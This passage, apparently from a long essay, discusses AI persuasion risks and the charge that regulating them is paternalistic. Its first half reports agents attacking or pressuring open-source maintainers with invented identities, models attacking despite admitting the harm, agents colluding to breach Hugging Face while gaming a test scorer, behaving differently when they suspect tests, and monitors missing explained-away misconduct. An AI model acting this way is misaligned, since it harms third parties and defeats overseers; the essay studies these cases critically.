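Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). They went back to the point just before the agent submitted the harmful code and edited the summary it used to remember its earlier work. They made up to 16 edits, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. They then either asked Mythos 5 about the situation or let it continue, with a simulator in place of the internet.

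After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. Yet when the researchers let it continue, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits. When they then added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would cause real harm.

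This supports the doubt about the moral refusal Thorstad got from GPT-4o, because a model's answers can be a poor guide to what it does during a long task.

Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had favoured finishing tasks, but they didn't know enough about Anthropic's training to confirm it.

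The replays have a weakness of their own, since they really were simulations. GPT-6 Astra recognised them as simulations so often that the researchers left it out of this part of the study.

### How common is the behaviour?

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated cyber challenges to measure how often eight models would attack outsiders. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver harmful code to someone outside the challenge and, when it did not, the main reason found in its written reasoning.

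| Model | Tried to deliver harmful code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
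| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Not every attempt involved putting pressure on a person. The results also mix propensity with capability. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, mostly because of practical obstacles, so a more capable model with the same propensity might have a much worse record.

The newer Anthropic models did far better than Mythos 5, which suggests that greater capability doesn't inevitably lead to this behaviour. But they were also much more likely to suspect a test of their alignment (whether they would behave as intended), a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. It is therefore unclear whether the newer models are better behaved or just better at recognising the test. GPT-6 Astra's result may make it look worse than it is, because in 89% of runs it stated that the results of its actions were fabricated, and it might be more careful with real people.

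In *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Kumari reports that Anthropic's own analysis found Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the original run, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. So the attack was not a fluke for Mythos 5, at least from that point onwards. The replays don't measure how often it would reach such a point in ordinary work, and AISI says there is no clear indication of similar activity outside tests.

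### The agent that attacked a maintainer's reputation

In February 2026 an agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a small change to matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts, meant to make it slightly faster. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. He explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions, and that he had set this task aside to help beginners learn. The agent responded by publishing a 1,100-word attack on him. Willison notes that it also posted a link to the attack in the discussion of its rejected change.

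The agent was active day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours into that period. Shambaugh considers this good evidence that it was running by itself, but it remains uncertain whether a person told it to retaliate.

The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and claimed to have sent the agent little more than replies of five to ten words. After the agent reported that people were criticising it, the operator told it to "act more professional". No outsider has been able to verify this account.

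The operator also published the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a programming "God" and told it not to back down or let anyone "bully or intimidate" it. This doesn't instruct the agent to attack anyone, but it makes an attack less surprising. The agent could edit the file, so either it or the operator could have written these lines. Shambaugh puts the chance that the agent acted without direction at 75%, that the operator ordered or approved the attack at 20%, and that a human was pretending to be an AI at 5%.

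The agent published an apology but went on submitting code to other projects. The operator kept it running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh asked for it to be shut down, and its account then became inactive. Matplotlib never accepted the change, and its maintainers decided the speed gain was too unreliable to be worthwhile anyway.

Shambaugh was unusually hard to intimidate. He knew how such agents worked, so he didn't have to fear that an obsessive person might come to his house, and he had time to write a detailed reply the same day. The attack worked better on other people. He estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, generally where people had followed a link to its article rather than his. This is a rough estimate by the target of the attack, and people risk little by siding with a stranger online. Still, it suggests that open vigilance protects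 people less when they have heard only one side.

### Agents that helped one another

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated through an unsanctioned message board during a cybersecurity test. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. According to the summary of their findings in Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), the attack was part of the agents' research into how to trick the test's automated scorer.

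Here the agents formed a coalition against the wishes of the company running them, so that part of the claim by Bengio and colleagues is no longer only theoretical. However, the agents were trying to get better test results and did not need to win over any people. AISI saw a smaller example when an agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge.

### Could an AI keep it up for two years?

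A person or group has already succeeded with the strategy the AISI agent used. XZ Utils is a set of data compression tools included in most Linux systems. From late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent useful improvements to its maintainer, who was running the project almost alone in his spare time. Other accounts, probably also false, complained that he was too slow and urged him to share control. The maintainer agreed, and by 2023 Jia Tan could publish new versions. In early 2024, Jia Tan added hidden code that would have given outsiders access to other people's computers.

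Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the code that March when he looked into why logging in took half a second longer than usual. By then it had reached only test versions of a few Linux systems. No one has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

Jia Tan and the AISI agent both used invented people to put pressure on a maintainer. The main difference is that Jia Tan first did about two years of good work, while the AISI agent did everything between 25 and 28 July, which gave the maintainer hardly any reason to trust it. MJ Rathbun began a public quarrel after only one rejection.

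No AI system is known to have carried out a deception lasting two years. To do so, a system would have to behave well for hundreds of days while keeping track of its purpose, whereas Claudius, an AI agent that ran an office shop, brought back its discounts within days of abolishing them. The developer would probably also replace the model before the plan was finished, as OpenAI did even with GPT-4o.

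Other parts of the strategy would suit an AI well. Jia Tan earned trust by writing useful code, which AI agents increasingly do, and an agent could help hundreds of projects at once. In AISI's tests, later agents found and used the accounts and instructions an earlier one had left, so agents could in principle continue a plan across runs by passing on a false identity, perhaps even to a newer model.

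### How much do the failures show?

Critics can no longer call the claim purely speculative, since agents have tried to deceive and pressure people without instructions to do so. On the other hand, both maintainers held firm, as Mercier would expect. Two failures are very few, though. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the highest success rate that remains consistent with this at the usual 95% level is

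1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If every attempt fails, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 78% for two attempts, 26% for ten and 3% for a hundred. Even if agents succeeded 30% of the time, two attempts would both fail about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). The 100 simulated challenges can't narrow the estimate because they included no real people to persuade.

Successes may also be harder to see than failures. A maintainer who catches a fraud will probably warn others, but one who falls for it sees only a helpful contributor, as everyone did with Jia Tan until March 2024. Let *p* be the true success rate, *s* the share of successes that come to light and *f* the share of failures that do. Among the attempts people know about, the share that succeeded is then

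*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

If one attempt in five succeeded, and 5% of successes and 50% of failures came to light, successes would make up only 2.4% of the known cases. These numbers are invented, and failures could in fact be less likely to come to light than successes. Most maintainers who receive a clumsy message from an agent probably delete it and tell nobody, so thousands of failures may never become known.

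Developers can search their own records for missed cases. Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that an earlier scan had flagged for signs of internet access. Claude found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about, which didn't include AISI's, and no others as severe. This is somewhat reassuring, but such a search depends on the reviewing model recognising misconduct that the agent has explained away. Järviniemi and colleagues note that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed an earlier Mythos 5 incident for that reason. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in it, and weren't confident that they would have noticed if the model had lied to them.

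Nobody can run such a search on agents that private individuals operate with their own accounts. Shambaugh could reconstruct what MJ Rathbun did because it worked in public, but outsiders would find very little evidence of an agent that approached people by private email.

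## The charge of paternalism

Some critics call the claim paternalistic because they find it condescending to voters, customers and ministers. They also object that the proposed remedies would let somebody else decide what people may hear.

Electe's newsletter article *Harari Is Reading the Real Risk of AI Wrong* makes both complaints against the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who wrote the *Science* article with 24 others. It argues that Harari needs people to be passive, because only a passive public would require the watchdog institutions he favours. But the two complaints are independent, since someone who is easily fooled may still have a right to hear whatever he likes, and people who are hard to fool may still want a law against fraud.

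### Do the worriers just think other people are gullible?

Mercier's evidence suggests that people are less gullible than is commonly thought. The sociologist W. Phillips Davison offered a possible reason for the common view in *The Third-Person Effect in Communication* (1983), where he proposed that people expect a message to affect others more than themselves. In one of his examples, from the Second World War, the Japanese dropped leaflets on a unit of black American soldiers with white officers on Iwo Jima, telling the soldiers that this was a white man's war and urging them to surrender or desert. Davison knew of no evidence that the leaflets affected the soldiers, but the army withdrew the unit the next day. He suspected that the officers had acted on what they imagined the leaflets would do to their men.

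Davison also asked small groups of people how much campaign messages and advertisements would influence them and other people. They generally expected a larger effect on others, and later researchers have found the same pattern many times. Davison remarked that it is hard to find a censor who admits that the material he wants to ban has harmed him.

Sacha Altay and Alberto Acerbi (2023) applied this idea to fake news in *People believe misinformation is a threat because they assume others are gullible*. They surveyed about 1,200 people in Britain and the United States. The best predictor of how dangerous people considered online misinformation was how much more vulnerable to it they thought other people, especially strangers, were than themselves. Dislike of new technology was a weaker and less consistent predictor. People who worried more were also more willing to share alarming stories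 about misinformation.

Altay and Acerbi did not ask about AI systems that pursue goals of their own. If the same pattern holds for such systems, public alarm about persuasive AI is poor evidence that the danger is real, because people might be just as alarmed if it weren't. Experts who share the alarm should check whether they have evidence that other people are easily persuaded or are only assuming it.

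None of this shows that the worry is false, because people can hold a true belief for a bad reason. The surveys can't show which came first, since some people may have become worried after watching a relative fall for a fraud.

Most people can even be correct in thinking that others are more vulnerable than they are. Suppose a fraudulent message would fool three particular people in every hundred and nobody else. The average chance of being fooled is then 3%, and 97 people out of 100 are right to think their own chance is below average. They would be wrong to conclude that the typical person would be fooled. An AI system that needed only a few helpers would look for the small minority who would be.

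People may also think others are more easily influenced than themselves (the third-person effect) because they underestimate the influence on themselves. For instance, the analysts who took most of the credit for their recommendation had followed the AI agent about as much as the rest. If such underestimation is common, the third-person effect makes the danger worse, because people who believe that only others need to be careful will take fewer precautions.

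Much of the claim doesn't require anyone to be gullible. A manager who relies on a system that has been right for two years is behaving sensibly, and a bank that automates its loan decisions to keep up with its rivals has not been tricked. The complaint of condescension applies mainly to the idea that AI could persuade people to act against their better judgement.

### Who decides what people may hear?

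The complaint about remedies has a long history in philosophy. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that anyone who silences an opinion assumes that he can't be wrong about it. T. M. Scanlon made the argument more exact in *A Theory of Freedom of Expression* (1972), holding that a government may not restrict speech on the ground that it would lead listeners to believe something false or convince them that a harmful act was worth doing. He argued that people who think for themselves could let a government punish harmful acts, but not let it decide which arguments they are fit to hear. Scanlon later came to think that this principle was too strict, partly because it left too little room for rules on advertising.

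In *Epistemic Paternalism*, Alvin Goldman (1991) defended some control over what people hear. Philosophers now use his title to mean interfering with the information people get, without consulting them, to help them reach the truth. A judge does this when she keeps jurors from learning about a defendant's earlier crimes because the jurors might give those crimes too much weight. Most people accept this, so they can't consistently object to every case of epistemic paternalism. But lawyers for both sides can argue about what the jury should hear, and a higher court can review the judge's decision, whereas users may not even find out when a company changes what its chatbot will say.

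Even strong defenders of free choice usually make an exception for deception. Respecting people's choices means letting them act on their own view of the reasons, and a liar interferes with this by giving them false reasons. In *The Right to Lie*, Christine Korsgaard (1986) develops Kant's point that people can't agree to be deceived, because they would have to know about the deception and then it wouldn't work. A law against fraud therefore doesn't override anything the victim has chosen. The legal scholar David Strauss (1991) similarly argued in *Persuasion, Autonomy, and Freedom of Expression* that governments may not restrict speech on the grounds that it might persuade people, but that lies don't deserve this protection.

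The exception clearly covers the AI that posed as a trauma counsellor on Reddit and the agent that invented several people to pressure a software maintainer. It doesn't cover an AI that wins an argument with 37 true statements. The persuasive models in the British experiments fall in between, because many of their claims were inaccurate but nobody had told them to lie. The listener has no more chance to agree to an accidental falsehood than to a deliberate one, but most people would hesitate to call the accidental one deception.

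In the draft paper *Sophistry on Steroids?*, Robin McKenna sets deception aside and asks whether honest persuasion by AI would be a problem. Since an AI may not have intentions, McKenna treats the company behind it as the persuader. The company persuades people rationally if it gives them reasons through the AI and, as it intended, they change their minds because they recognise some of those reasons. McKenna sees nothing irrational in changing one's mind this way. Chatbots make mistakes, but so do the friends and newspapers people would otherwise consult.

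McKenna also agrees with Mercier that people are hard to persuade, and doubts that AI will ever be much better at persuading them than humans are. McKenna worries about how many arguments AI can produce and who owns it. To think well about a public question, people need what McKenna calls a "marketplace of arguments", where others supply good arguments on several sides. A person needs time to write and publish an argument, while the few companies that can afford to build the largest models could generate enormous numbers of them in minutes. Even if these companies meant well, they could determine which side appeared to have the better case.

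This worry isn't condescending, because people who weigh every argument sensibly can still go wrong if they have heard mostly one side. But McKenna also gives critics of regulation some support. Under a rule that AI may persuade people only of what is true, health officials might use a chatbot to promote a new vaccine. People who trust the vaccine would think the officials had obeyed the rule, and people who don't would think they had broken it, so the rule would give the two sides something else to fight about.

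### The rules of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the EU

Three existing rules show what such restrictions look like. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the dangerous abilities the company tests for before releasing a model. Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to a similar framework that September. Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative uses of AI.

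| Rule | What it covers | Harm required | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Persuasion is no longer among the abilities the framework tracks | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Company policy |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes contexts | Extra harm "at severe scale" | Company policy |
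| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Selling or using AI that employs subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Significant harm to a person or group | Law, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

OpenAI used to track persuasion as one of four categories in its December 2023 framework, along with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and the ability to act autonomously. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a model would have reached the highest level if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their natural interest. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't become much better than trained people at a very similar kind of persuasion.

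Under the 2025 version, OpenAI tracks an ability only if it meets five criteria. The ability must be measurable, and there must be a plausible way for it to cause harm that is severe, new with advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to put right. The company says that persuasion doesn't meet the criteria, but not which ones it fails. It also says that many of the risks need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It deals with persuasion by banning the use of its products to manipulate political views and investigating misuse.

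The amount of harm required may be the main obstacle. Reaching $200 billion would take 8,000 frauds the size of the $25 million one against Arup. Persuasion can do a great deal of damage through many small harms without causing a single disaster of that size.

OpenAI did not give respect for listeners as a reason for this decision, so critics of paternalism can't cite it as support. The company also kept a list of AI abilities that it studies but does not formally track, including acquiring resources, resisting shutdown, colluding with overseer models, and carrying out long operations that may involve tricking people. Bengio and colleagues fear something closer to these abilities than to chatbots that change voters' minds.

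Opinion was divided on OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, report that one expert called it a mistake, while another thought it reasonable because the risk is amorphous and hard to test. Zach Stein-Perlman criticises much of the framework in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, but thought dropping persuasion was right.

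OpenAI has since had to address the subject again. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), written to show how the company meets Californian and European requirements, lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. It also uses a much lower bar for severe harm, which includes more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage from a single incident. But OpenAI sets no levels of danger for manipulation, calls its approach "exploratory", and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) includes a threshold for harmful manipulation.

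The older framework is also due to change. OpenAI announced in August that the document, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer suited the systems it was building (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). On 1 September it was still using the framework to classify its new model (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*). In late October it revised the separate document that describes how its models should behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that models should now help users make their own decisions, and that OpenAI admits current models don't yet fully follow the document.

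Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold concerns models that someone "could" misuse, so it covers a dishonest campaign manager more directly than an AI with undesirable goals. The company dealt separately with models that might interfere with people's ability to direct them or shut them down. The manipulation threshold builds on the company's research into AI manipulation, including work by El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues. Their later experiments measured changes of opinion and small donations, and inferring harm on a severe scale from those results requires much further judgement.

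The European ban has applied since February 2025 and has the narrowest wording. It applies only when an AI uses one of the forbidden techniques and distorts people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". The distortion must lead them to make a decision that they would not otherwise have made and that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The ban applies even if the company did not intend the distortion. A good argument leaves people able to make an informed decision, however persuasive it is, so the ban doesn't cover it.

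OpenAI and Google DeepMind restrict what they release, and the EU restricts those who sell or deploy AI systems, so none of the three rules forbids anyone from listening to an AI.

### Rules for developers

Defenders of such rules can therefore answer that the rules restrain the speaker and leave the listener free. Some rules do this, such as the monitoring that Constantin says OpenAI made compulsory for its most capable models in training. It checks the models' internal activity as they produce each piece of text, should raise an alert within 30 minutes if something looks wrong, and requires about 20% more computing. If this stopped an agent from inventing false identities to pressure a maintainer, it would not deprive anyone of an argument they might have wanted to hear.

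Other rules restrict listeners indirectly. If a company trains its chatbot not to argue for a certain policy, users can't hear the case for that policy from it. They can go elsewhere, but if the few leading companies all adopt similar rules, a good version of the argument may become harder to find. The concentration that worries McKenna is also a problem for the remedy, because the companies that could flood public debate also write many of the rules about what their models will say.

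Monitoring after release raises a different problem, the loss of privacy. OpenAI lists automated detection and human review among its methods, so the company may examine its customers' conversations to look for manipulation. Some users would rather risk being manipulated by a chatbot than have their conversations examined.

Requiring an AI to say what it is and whom it works for would take nothing away from the listener. But it might not protect people much, since Tomaino found that people argue back less when they believe they are talking to an AI.

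### Officials and experts

The claim is partly about key decision-makers, and the usual complaint about paternalism doesn't fit them well. Paternalism means interfering with people for their own good. A rule that stops a procurement officer from accepting gifts protects taxpayers, and she agreed to it when she took the job. A government could likewise forbid her to award a contract on the advice of an AI system that nobody had checked. A shopper who follows a chatbot's bad advice may waste £50 of his own money, but an officer who does so may cost a million residents £50 each, even though they never chose to rely on the chatbot.

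This argument doesn't justify restricting what ordinary voters hear, even though their votes also affect other people. Officials accept special duties along with their powers, and they answer to somebody for how they use them. Voters are the people the government answers to. If it could shield them from arguments because they might vote badly, it would be choosing its own judges. The argument supports rules about how officials use AI at work, but not about what they may read at home or what anyone else may hear.

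Defenders add that experts are swayed too, as the experiment with trained analysts showed. People who warn that they could be fooled themselves are not looking down on others.

This answers the complaint about condescension but strengthens the complaint about remedies. If experts are easily influenced, so are the regulators and company staff who would decide which uses of AI count as manipulative, and they might use AI to help them decide. A regulator whose AI adviser leaned towards one side could come to see the other side's arguments as suspicious, without anybody intending it.

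### How far can "manipulation" stretch?

Critics reply that the argument depends on the word "manipulation", which people tend to apply to any persuasion toward views they dislike. In OpenAI's 2026 framework, harmful manipulation includes "coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion". Most election campaigns are coordinated attempts to change public opinion, and their opponents often call them manipulative.

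Honest speakers use many of the techniques that rules could target. The eight techniques that Akbulut and colleagues searched for included appeals to fear and guilt. A doctor who tells a smoker what lung cancer is like is appealing to fear, and a charity that describes a famine may well make people feel guilty. Leaving out these details would make their accounts less truthful.

A filter for such techniques could easily remove more good arguments than bad ones. Suppose that 200 of every 10,000 persuasive messages are manipulative, and that the filter catches 90% of those but also blocks 5% of the honest ones. It would block

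200 × 0.90 = 180 manipulative messages

9,800 × 0.05 = 490 honest messages.

Nearly three-quarters of the messages removed by a filter for manipulative messages would be honest. This figure is based on invented numbers, and the filter would do much better if manipulative messages were common or if it made fewer mistakes, though someone would still have to decide what counted as a mistake.

A rule could instead focus on effects, as Google DeepMind's does when it refers to substantial changes in belief. But good arguments also change beliefs, so the company has to judge which changes are harmful, and people with different politics will disagree about that.

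The European ban avoids some of these difficulties by requiring a forbidden technique, an impaired decision and significant harm all at once. The price is that it may be hard to prove. In the shopping experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 61.4% of people switched to a harmful purchase after talking to a manipulative adviser, compared with 28.3% after talking to a neutral one. If the manipulation put nobody off, the share of these switchers who would not have switched otherwise was

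(61.4 − 28.3) / 61.4 ≈ 54%.

The data don't show which half a given customer belonged to. The ban also covers effects on groups, so a regulator might rely on averages like these. But the regulator would need a comparison group, which real companies seldom have a reason to create.

The vagueness of the word "manipulation" is a good reason to write rules narrowly, but not a reason to have none. Courts disagree about what counts as fraud or negligence, yet there are plenty of clear cases of each. An agent that invents a person to recommend its own code is a clear case of manipulation.

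### A chatbot that argues against conspiracy theories

Costello, Pennycook and Rand's chatbot, which weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories, is a harder case because it was meant to help. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, draw on their own analysis of the published conversations. The model wrote 1.4 million words from one paragraph of instructions. The paragraph included how strongly the user believed the theory and the user's own explanation, and instructed the model to persuade the user "very effectively" to stop believing. The model often asked open questions and affirmed what people had said, as counsellors do, although the instructions didn't mention these techniques.

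This was hardly paternalistic on the usual definition, since the chatbot took no information away from anyone and worked mainly by giving people evidence. When a professional fact-checker examined 128 of its claims, 99.2% were true and none were false. Its success also suggests that people who believe strange things can respond to good reasons, as critics of the idea that people are gullible have argued.

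The philosopher George Tsai (2014), whom McKenna cites, argues in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* that even giving someone reasons can be paternalistic when the speaker distrusts that person's ability to weigh them and so intrudes on a matter the person is entitled to think through alone. Using a chatbot to correct people who believe conspiracy theories assumes that they have failed to think properly.

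Some participants clearly resented the chatbot. One told it, "I can't argue with a computer", and another was sick of talking to "a pile of wires and electrical impulses". Others thought it naively accepted whatever official sources said, or argued that liberals had programmed all AI chatbots. Wardle and colleagues warn that the experience may have strengthened the beliefs of people like these, and want an independent board to consider whether it is ethical to try to persuade people on particular topics at all.

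A general ban on persuasive AI would prohibit this chatbot along with the dishonest ones. The European ban probably wouldn't cover it, because it didn't need to deceive anyone or impair their judgement. It did change beliefs systematically, so whether a rule about effects allowed it would depend on whether the people enforcing the rule thought the change was for the better.

Replacing "stop" with "start" in the chatbot's instructions would make it promote conspiracy theories. A rule against deception would often prohibit this, because most such theories are false and the chatbot would have to invent evidence for them. But some conspiracies are real. Costello and colleagues found that their chatbot did not reduce belief in true ones, but the evidence for those was already public. In the summer of 1972, the evidence that Richard Nixon's White House was involved in the Watergate burglary was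 not yet public, and a chatbot that relied on official statements might have talked people out of suspecting it. The chatbot could have done so without deliberately lying, and its users would have needed to hear from the reporters who thought otherwise.
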